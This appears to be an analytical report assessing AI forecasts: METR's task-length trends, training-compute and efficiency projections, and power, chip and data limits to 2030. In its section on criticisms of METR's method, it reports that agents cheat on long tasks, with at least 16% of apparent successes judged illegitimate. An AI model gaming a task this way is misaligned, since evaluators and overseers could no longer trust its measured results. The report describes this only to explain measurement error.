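The two statements also imply different growth rates. An increase from 18 minutes to GPT-5's 137 minutes in a year means doubling about every four months, while an increase from 10 minutes to 30 means doubling every seven and a half months. The second rate would be faster if "under 10" meant, say, six minutes. METR finds very similar trends at the two success rates, so rounding probably explains much of the difference.

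### The projection to 2030

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues extrapolated the trend. If it continued, agents would be able to complete well-specified software tasks lasting several days by 2030. They did not predict that it would. They thought shortages of data or energy might slow progress, and that it might speed up dramatically if AI began to accelerate AI research.

The arithmetic is simple. Over the long run, horizons had doubled about every seven months, so four years contain 48/7, or nearly 6.9, doublings. The growth is

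2^(48/7) ≈ 116

and 116 times half an hour is about 58 hours, or seven working days.

Horizons have grown faster than this in recent years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR's current fit for models released after 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, November 2026) put it at roughly 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information.

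| Doubling time | Growth in four years | Length reached from 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 116-fold | 58 hours |
| 185 days | About 240-fold | 119 hours |
| 135 days | About 1,800-fold | 905 hours |
| 129 days | About 2,600-fold | 1,280 hours |
| 3.6 months | About 10,300-fold | 5,160 hours |

A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so by early 2030 the slowest trend leads to tasks of a week and a half and the fastest to tasks of two and a half years. The 95% confidence interval of METR's own fit, 104 to 158 days, alone gives a range of about 300 to 8,500 hours.

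The measure may stop making sense at such lengths. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that several people can't usefully share a typical one-hour task, because each action depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to divide. She suspects that most software projects lasting many months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each.

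If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a project of any size going, with some managing and others doing the work. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it. It might take two months just to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who don't understand the whole.

She suggested that a mathematician's struggle with one hard conjecture until a breakthrough might be a true year-long task. She wrote that in March 2026, before AI had begun to solve famous open problems.

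### METR runs short of long tasks

Even at much shorter lengths, METR has had trouble keeping its tasks hard enough to measure what agents can do. In January 2026, it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

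The existing tasks were soon inadequate, and METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that it had to build and add "much longer tasks". A month later, in a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) acknowledged that none of its tasks took more than 30 hours. Because there are so few tasks, the kinds that happen to be common at a given length strongly affect the result, and often make a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

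Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because the model did well even on the longest tasks, so METR had few failures to use in estimating its limit. Of 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

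In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In its October summary, Metavert puts the task length for leading models at 16 hours or more at a 50% success rate and three to four hours at an 80% success rate.

METR then made a larger change, introducing a new set with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they also warn in the title that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

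A working week is near the top of what Cotra expected in January 2026, when her central forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours and she gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she thought that forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. A working week is well short of that guess, though METR might not have been able to measure 100 hours even if agents had reached it.

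### Criticisms of the method

METR's chart has become very influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who says the chart introduced many people to the idea that AI will be a big deal. That influence has led critics to look closely at the chart's statistics.

One weakness of METR's analysis is that it treats the human time for each task as exact, although that time may come from a few people or from an estimate. It also ignores failed human attempts. The pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

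The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every horizon, which does not change the growth rate. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and mean that horizons are growing faster than the chart shows.

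Doubling the length of task that AI agents can finish may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI in the range from about two to 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

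The rise in the 2026 edition, from under 10 minutes to half an hour, falls almost entirely within the easy stretch. That was good reason to worry that the trend would slow once agents reached harder tasks. It did not slow, and the 80% horizon went from about half an hour to three or four hours within a year.

A more serious criticism, made in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, is that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long. METR's curve doesn't account for how much tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Accounting for this shortens the horizon, because very hard tasks lower it more than very easy ones raise it. If the criticism is right, the half-hour horizon of February 2026 should have been about three minutes.

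The same analysis puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months, so a tenfold error delays the forecast date for any given horizon by little more than a year. Its other main claim, that METR's data fit several growth curves, matters more for a projection to 2030. METR replies that steady exponential growth fitted the models of 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It also sees no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped trend would require. But an S-shaped trend looks exponential in its early stages, so this evidence cannot rule out a later slowdown.

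Agents can also cheat. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR checks for cheating and corrects the scores, but cheating may be harder to spot on long tasks, and each missed case affects the results more because there are few such tasks.

METR accepts the most common objection, that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Most jobs involve other people and have goals that a program can't score. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

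### Agents outside software

The First Key Update reported that horizons seemed to be growing at rates similar to those in software for using a computer through its screen and for driving a car. The evidence there was weaker than for software, and AI could manage only shorter tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent with a ten-hour horizon in programming might therefore have a horizon of a few minutes in another job.

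It is still unclear whether agents are improving as quickly in other fields as in software. If they are, a field where the horizon is 33 times shorter would be about five doublings behind, and agents would reach software's current horizon there in about 21 months, at 129 days per doubling. If they are improving more slowly elsewhere, the gap will grow, and METR's chart will become a worse guide to most jobs.

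Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. He compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates that extend METR's horizons to newer models. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the estimates implied.

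His comparison uses extrapolated horizons rather than ones METR measured, so extrapolation error may explain part of the gap. Four months is also a short time to judge a trend. But OpenAI itself reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

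The November tasks that METR designed to test judgment support the same conclusion. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, an improvement on models a year earlier, which were clearly below it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who helped write the 2026 edition, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

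Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities. That standard is demanding, and a model that misses it may still save its user a lot of time. But someone has to find and fix the model's mistakes, so the agent is not yet doing the job independently.

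Almost all of this evidence comes from organisations that study or build AI. It covers research, writing and programming much better than it covers nursing, accountancy or running a shop.

### Verdict on multi-day projects and the projection

The judgment that AI could not independently carry out multi-day projects has been *overtaken*. It was clearly right in January 2025, when the best 50% horizon was well under an hour. It was probably still right when Bengio and colleagues finished the 2026 edition, with Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours. By November 2026, agents could finish some software tasks that take a person a working week.

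Some AI agents had completed much longer tasks. Cotra mentions a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer), either of which would take one person weeks or months to build. The wording of the January 2025 report also covered research. Many of the mathematical results that OpenAI posted in October 2026 would have been long projects for a human mathematician, and the model mostly worked from a single prompt.

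These projects had exact goals, though. The judgment still holds for work in which the agent must also decide what counts as a good result, which includes much of what people call a "project". The editions would have remained more accurate if they had made this distinction, as the 2026 edition did for mathematics and programming when it limited its claims about AI's abilities to well-posed problems and well-defined tasks.

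The projection to 2030 is *not yet due*, but agents are well ahead of it. If the 80% horizon had doubled every seven months from half an hour, it would have reached three to four hours in the second half of 2027. Agents reached that range by October 2026. At METR's current doubling time, they would reach 58 hours in early 2028, about two years before the projection's date. Progress could slow sharply and the projection would still come true. A policymaker who planned around the seven-month trend would have had less time to prepare than it implied, at least for software.

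## How much training compute would grow by the end of 2026

In May 2024, Bengio wrote that if recent trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times as much compute as the largest models of 2023. Their methods would also use that compute 3 to 20 times more efficiently.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report kept only the top of the earlier compute range, "roughly 100x", and put the gain in efficiency at about 27-fold. The 2026 edition's chapter on future capabilities has no figure for the end of 2026 and gives projections for 2030 instead.

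Multiplying the projected growth in training compute by the projected gain in efficiency gives the growth in what researchers call "effective compute". A model with 40 times the compute and methods three times as efficient should do about as well as one with 120 times the compute and 2023 methods. The May 2024 projection implies that effective compute would grow 120-fold to 2,000-fold, and the January 2025 figures imply about 2,700-fold.

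### Growth rates of compute and data

In the first two editions, Bengio used a growth rate for training compute of 4x a year, the average for notable models since 2010. He warned in May 2024 that there was too little data to tell whether the trend had changed in the 2020s. The 2026 edition gives a rate of about 5x a year, but only for the most compute-intensive models. Epoch AI, which supplies most of the series' figures on compute, gives the same rate for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x.

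Most of this growth came from spending. A dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computation each year, so fourfold annual growth required companies to roughly triple their spending on their largest runs each year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs.

Training data grew more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year according to all three full-length editions. Other figures in the interim report don't quite fit that rate. It also gives growth of ten times every three years, which is only about 2.2 times a year. Its example, an increase from two billion tokens for the first transformer model in 2017 to over three trillion in 2023, works out at 3.4 times a year. Comparing an early model with one of the largest later ones tends to exaggerate the trend.

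Data and compute are linked by a rule of thumb for pre-training:

compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token of data. If compute grows fourfold in a year and data grows 2.5-fold, the number of weights can grow only 1.6-fold. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, only those weights count.

### Why the starting date matters

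The interim report uses two baselines. Its summary compares the models of late 2026 with the largest "published in 2023", but its chapter on capabilities compares them with the largest "currently published", meaning as of spring 2024. At a constant growth rate, a baseline even a few months later makes the projected increase much smaller.

| Starting date | Years to the end of 2026 | Growth at 4 times a year | Growth at 5 times a year |
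|---|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.8 | About 190-fold | About 450-fold |
| End of 2023 | 3 | 64-fold | 125-fold |
| April 2024 | 2.7 | 42-fold | 77-fold |

At fourfold growth a year, the bottom of Bengio's range for training compute, 40-fold, matches a start in April 2024. The top, 100-fold, matches a start in September 2023. His range for efficiency also matches the April 2024 start, since growth of 1.5 to 3 times a year over 2.7 years gives a total of about 3-fold to 19-fold. The compute range seems to reflect uncertainty about the starting point more than about the growth rate. Even a modest change in the rate, from four to five times a year, would have made the figures between 1.8 and 2.4 times as large.

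The January 2025 report is similarly ambiguous about the starting point. It measures the hundredfold growth from the largest models of 2023 in one place and from GPT-4 in another. These starting points give 64-fold and 190-fold growth. "Roughly 100x" is a reasonable compromise, but it hides how far apart the two figures are.

### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed compute

Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. If a company reveals the size of a model and its training data, they can use the formula above. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

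6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If a company reveals its hardware instead, outsiders can estimate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed the chips achieved in practice. A hypothetical run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would use about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it lasted 60 days at 30% of top speed, and about 5.2 × 10²⁶ if it lasted 120 days at 50%. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips, but not the length of the run or the share of top speed, could still be wrong by a factor of three.

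When there is too little information for either method, Epoch AI estimates compute from performance, using benchmark scores for language models. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it searched two leaderboards that focus on Chinese models and picked out those that scored higher than models just below that level, such as Llama 3 70B. Image and video models have fewer standard benchmarks, so it relied on other measures of quality, such as user preferences.

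With this last method, researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether a model did well because its developer used a lot of compute or because the developer used it efficiently. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 but probably used less compute, so an estimate from their scores would have put the two in the wrong order. As training methods improve, these estimates will tend to be too high unless researchers correct for the improvement.

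Estimates of training compute have a stated error of a factor of two in either direction, or a factor of five for GPT-4 and other recent models with undisclosed figures. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the true figure could be from 4 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. This 25-fold range is much wider than the gap between 40-fold and 100-fold growth.

### The largest known models

The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. How much growth this represents depends on which 2023 model it is compared with.

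| Largest model of 2023 | Estimated compute | Grok 4 as a multiple | Compute needed for 40-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2, the largest with a public figure | 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 25 | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Grok 4's training compute falls within the projected range only if the baseline is Inflection-2, the largest 2023 model with a public compute figure. The projection, however, referred to the largest models of 2023, whether or not their compute figures were public. With GPT-4 as the baseline, the central estimate is that Grok 4 used 25 times as much compute, but the uncertainty in GPT-4's figure alone means the multiple could be anywhere from 5 to 125.

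Other leading models used much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's statement that most of its leading models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that many took considerably less. Anthropic later clarified that this included reinforcement learning. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would use only about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4.

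Another forum user replied that the statement covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, but not necessarily all. Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more training compute. Still, Anthropic included some models that had advanced the state of the art. Few readers of the January 2025 report would have expected models trained at this scale to do that.

Reinforcement learning makes the comparison harder because the growth rate in the January 2025 report is for pre-training, while the one in the interim report is for training in general. When xAI released Grok 4, it said it had used reinforcement learning on about the same scale as pre-training. If each took half of the compute, pre-training used only about 12 times GPT-4's total.

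People outside the companies also find the compute used for reinforcement learning harder to estimate, because much of it goes to generating attempts at problems. They would need to know how many attempts the model made and how long these were. Without those figures, they cannot tell which models of 2026, if any, used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

### Whether a larger run could have gone unnoticed

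A training run only 60% larger than Grok 4's would have reached 40 times GPT-4's compute, and companies had the hardware for it. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete over 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. He expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double that number by the end of 2026. A single run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would take five months at a rate of 20 a month, or two and a half months at 40.

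This assumes that a company would use its whole data centre for one model, which would be expensive. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, and they also need chips to serve their users. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity grew by about 3.3 times a year from 2022, or 36-fold in three years. A training run that grew 100-fold in that time would need nearly three times as large a share of the world's AI chips.

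The total may also be growing more slowly than before. Stewart and two colleagues at Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

Companies also had less reason to make each training run larger once reasoning training and inference scaling offered cheaper improvements. In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers at Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, at least at OpenAI, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably not repeat the drop in training compute.

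The companies could settle the question by publishing their training compute figures. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, called on them in December to do so for every model, since they already know the numbers and could release them immediately. Until they do, the largest known training run is only a minimum for the largest that took place.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

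The second half of the projection is about how much compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. A new method that needs a quarter as much compute as an old one is four times as efficient.

Researchers can measure efficiency in image classification quite directly, by finding how much compute later networks need to match the accuracy of the best network of 2012. By 2019, networks needed 44 times less, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. In game-playing, researchers count training examples instead of operations, and the number needed has halved every 5 to 20 months.

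Language models are harder to compare, since few pairs from different years perform equally well. Researchers therefore collect results from many models and fit a scaling law with an extra term for the year. In a simplified version, a model's performance depends on

effective compute = *C* × *g*ᵗ

where *C* is the compute its developer used, *t* is the number of years since some starting date, and *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency. The researchers look for the value of *g* that best fits the results. If a new model does as well as one from three years earlier with 1/27 of the compute, *g* is 3.

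Using a single value of *g* means assuming that a new method helps small and large models equally. A study cited in the January 2025 report found that some methods help more at larger scales. A gain measured on small models may therefore underestimate the gain on the largest ones, and an average over many sizes may be wrong for both small and large models.

The measure also leaves out progress that lets a model do new things, because there is no older model to compare it with. Bengio's examples are techniques that let a model take in much longer documents or use software tools.

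### Why the estimate changed

The interim report put the gain in efficiency at a factor of 1.5 to 3 a year. It also said that efficiency in image classification, game-playing and language modelling had risen tenfold every two to five years. That is a factor of about 1.6 (10^(1/5)) to 3.2 (10^(1/2)) a year, which is probably where the first range came from.

For language models alone, he reported that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is a gain of

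2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times a year

In January 2025, Bengio rounded this to three and warned of "higher uncertainty". New evidence does not seem to explain the change, because the interim report already contained the eight-month figure. Bengio had replaced a range for several fields with a central estimate for the most relevant one, which made sense for a report mainly about language models. But a reader who compared only the headline figures could easily have thought progress had sped up.

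The projected gain by the end of 2026 rose from 20-fold to 27-fold because the second figure covers a longer period. Both figures assume a threefold gain each year, but the first covers 2.7 years and the second covers 2.8 years rounded up to three. Without that rounding, the second figure would be about 23-fold.

The stated uncertainty was much larger by 2026. Bengio and colleagues again gave a central estimate of a threefold gain per year, but wrote that the evidence could not rule out anything from twofold to sixfold, which compounds to between 8-fold and 216-fold over three years. They also wrote that progress at the top of this range could cut the compute needed by 10 to 100 times by 2030. This looks like a mistake, since sixfold yearly gains compound to about 1,300-fold in four years, and a 10- to 100-fold gain requires only about 1.8- to 3.2-fold per year.

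### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The range in the 2026 edition comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). A study from 2024 cannot show how efficient the training methods of 2025 and 2026 were, including the reinforcement learning behind most reasoning models. The newer evidence is less direct, but most of it suggests fast progress.

GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.5 is one sign that training has become more efficient. But this is only one pair of models, and GPT-5 also benefited from extra computation at the time of use, which doesn't make training more efficient.

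The compute of the Claude models is stronger evidence. If one of them used five times as much compute as GPT-4, its methods would have to be 24 times as efficient as GPT-4's to reach the bottom of the projected 120-fold to 2,000-fold range for effective compute, and 400 times as efficient to reach the top. Leading models in 2026 were far more capable than GPT-4, so an efficiency gain of over 20-fold is quite plausible. But it hasn't been measured, because nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2023 would have needed to produce a model as good as these, or whether they could have done it at all.

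Stewart reported a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given level of AI performance, much faster than the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that Bengio estimated. But Stewart's figure measures the cost of running models, and a small model that is cheap to run may have needed a lot of compute to train.

### Verdict on compute and efficiency

The compute projection is unconfirmed, and on the public evidence it was too high, an outcome that none of the four standard verdicts covers. The largest known training run used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, not 40 or 100 times as much. An undisclosed run may well have passed 40 times, because Grok 4 was already well over a year old and larger data centres had since opened. The evidence for 100 times is much weaker.

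The efficiency projection has probably *held*, with the actual gain near the top of the 3-fold to 20-fold range or above it. A gain well above 20-fold would mean the projection has been *overtaken*, and the evidence is too indirect to rule that out.

This combination matters for rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A regulator who expected the best models of 2026 to need 100 times as much compute as those of 2023 might have set a threshold that many of the 2026 models never reached. backslashN raises the same worry about international agreements, many of which would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. If developers can build leading models with 10²⁶ FLOP or less, they may soon be able to do so on smaller clusters that nobody monitors.

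## Whether growth in compute can last until 2030

The interim report of May 2024 described an "ongoing debate" about how long companies could keep rapidly increasing the resources they put into AI. The January 2025 report said the existing trend was likely to be feasible until 2030, when the largest training runs would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. It predicted that shortages of data, chips, capital and local electricity would make the same pace much harder to sustain after the 2020s.

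The main new evidence was a single study, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, from August 2024. Bengio used it for his estimates of chip supply and for a chart of four physical limits. Bengio and colleagues list Anson Ho, an Epoch AI researcher, in their writing group for the 2026 edition.

### How Epoch AI estimated the limits

For each limit, Epoch AI projected the total supply in 2030, estimated how much of it one company could use for a single training run, and converted that amount into FLOP. For chips and power spread over several sites, it assumed one company could get 10% to 40% of the supply. It also assumed a run would last two to nine months. Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with different plausible values.

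| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 3,000 to 10 million |
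| Delays inside the computer | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP | 150,000 to 5 million |

Taking all the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

The delays in the last row arise because a model learns from its data in batches. Each batch changes the weights, so the next cannot start until the previous one has finished. Signals need a minimum time to pass through each layer, and larger models have more layers, which limits how many batches fit into a run of a given length. Even the low estimate of the largest run these delays would allow is 15 times larger than the run that Epoch AI thought feasible.

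The 2026 edition is less clear about how much growth to expect. Bengio and colleagues wrote that compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits, that the trend would lead to 3,000 times as much as "today", and that it implied 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. If "today" means Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, these figures come to about 6 × 10²⁸, 1.5 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the largest is 24 times the smallest. The 3,000-fold figure is well above Epoch AI's central estimate of what power and chips would allow, so the 10,000-fold figure is the safest one to test.

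### From a 10,000-fold run to its power demand

Epoch AI estimated the power for such a run by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days. The same assumptions give the answer step by step:

1. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the run needs 2 × 10²⁹.
2. Training runs have been getting longer, so assume three times Llama's 72 days. That is 216 days, or about 1.9 × 10⁷ seconds, and the chips must perform about 10²² operations per second.
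3. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster than the 16-bit numbers Meta used. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed, roughly what Meta's did, the run needs 13.4 million H100s.
4. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The total is 23 GW.
5. If the chips of 2030 do four times as much work per watt, the run needs 5.7 GW.

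Epoch AI rounds this to 6 GW, a little over 1% of the average power the United States generated in 2023.

The power needed depends heavily on the length of the run. Finishing in 72 days would take 17 GW, while spreading the same work over 300 days would take about 4 GW. Chips' energy efficiency may also improve faster than Epoch AI assumed in 2024. It estimated a gain of 28% a year, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the gain at roughly 40%. Over six years, that faster rate would reduce the power needed for the 216-day run to about 3 GW.

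### Electricity

In the interim report, Bengio wrote that a 960-megawatt (MW) data centre site, which Amazon had bought beside a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, could power a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's. This agrees with the method above, since 960 MW is enough for about 565,000 H100s, which would finish such a run in about 100 days at 16-bit precision. But the deal also showed how hard it can be to get power. According to Epoch AI, two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid its share of the grid's costs and wanted to cap its purchase at 300 MW.

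In January 2025, Bengio wrote that the largest runs of 2030 would need 1 to 5 GW. This may be a mix-up, because Epoch AI gives the same range for the power that one campus could supply, but estimates that the run would need 6 GW. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report raised the range to 4 to 16 GW, which fits the worked example much better.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that US construction could probably support runs of about 10 GW, so a lack of energy was unlikely to stop compute from growing before the end of the decade. That is true for much of their range, but a 16 GW run would need more power than they expected to be available.

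Most of the difficulty comes from the grid. A new transmission line typically takes about ten years, and new US power plants have recently waited an average of five years for a connection. Companies can avoid some of these delays by building gas or solar plants, which takes under two years, or by splitting a training run across several sites. Epoch AI expected that the largest company could gather about 8 GW for one run this way.

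Construction has been fast so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 GW when it was the largest known. If the record kept doubling at this rate from mid-2026, it would reach 6 GW around mid-2028.

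The largest known training runs use much less power than these sites could provide. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the record at just over 100 MW as of August 2026, less than a tenth of New Carlisle's capacity. The power used for leading runs had been doubling every year, and at that rate growing from 100 MW to 6 GW would take about six years.

One reason for the difference is that companies also need power for work other than training. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI internally forecasts its capacity will grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. AI companies have been dividing their power roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users. If OpenAI had 12 GW and kept to that division, it would have about 4 GW for training.

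### Chips

In all three full-length editions, Bengio and his colleagues noted that a new chip factory takes three to five years to build, so any new factory meant to supply a 2030 training run must be under way by about 2027. In May 2024, Bengio warned that supply chains might not keep up with demand. By January 2025, he thought companies could probably overcome this problem, because chip production could support training runs 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030. Bengio and his colleagues repeated this figure a year later, adding that growth would depend on continued investment. Epoch AI's central estimate was lower, at about 45,000 times, but still several times what the trend requires.

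Epoch AI did not expect a shortage of factories for the processors themselves to be the main problem. Making the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would take only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, Nvidia's main manufacturer, and Nvidia could outbid phone makers for more if necessary.

Epoch AI was more worried about two other parts of the process:

- **Packaging** joins a processor to stacks of memory to make a finished AI chip. It needs special equipment and trained staff. TSMC planned to more than double its capacity during 2024, then add 60% a year through 2026.
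- **High-bandwidth memory** supplies data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. Its makers had nearly sold out until 2026, and forecasts of later growth ranged from 45% to 60% a year.

The supply of chips has since grown about as fast as Epoch AI expected. It had assumed that manufacturers would make 30% to 100% more chips each year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, so total computing power would multiply by 1.9 to 2.9 annually. Since 2024, it has multiplied by about 2.5 a year. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. That is at least as many H100s as analysts expected Nvidia to ship in all of 2024.

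Training compute, however, has been growing about twice as fast as the supply of chips. This can continue for a while if leading companies take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of AI compute in 2025, so they had room to expand. But they also need chips to serve their customers, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

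Some observers think chips will be a tighter limit than power. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a second-hand summary of an interview, reports analyst Dylan Patel's view that memory and processors will hold AI back by 2030, but US power will not. The summary is a weak source, but the growth rates also support this view.

### Data

The May 2024 interim report said some researchers feared a shortage of good online text by 2030. The January 2025 report said there was probably enough data until then, but that projections beyond 2030 were very uncertain.

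The worked example gives an idea of the problem. Epoch AI assumed 20 tokens of data for each weight. With the usual six operations per weight per token, this means

compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, roughly 55 times as many as the largest known training sets of 2024 contained. The indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text, and Epoch AI expected it to grow by half by 2030.

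Much of that text is of little use. The makers of FineWeb, a public dataset, discarded about 85% of what they collected. If a developer discarded the same share of the 750 trillion tokens estimated for 2030, about 112 trillion would be left.

Developers can make up some of the difference by repeating data. Bengio cited research showing that training on the same text four times can be roughly as useful as training once on four times as much text, although further passes help less. This would make 112 trillion tokens equivalent to 450 trillion, enough for a training run about 3,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

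Images and video could provide much of the rest. Epoch AI estimated that they might add the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens, for a total of 850 trillion, which is just enough. But this assumes that nearly all of the material is usable and that an image or a second of video is worth 22 tokens of text. Epoch AI's plausible range was 2 to 290 tokens, which is a large part of why its data estimate is so uncertain.

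Bengio and colleagues also thought the main difficulty was data quality. Their 2026 estimate of high-quality public text was about 10 trillion tokens, less than the 15 trillion Meta had already used for Llama 3. They thought video could provide at least 100 times as much, but noted that a frame carries less meaning than a paragraph, so developers would need new methods for models to learn much from video.

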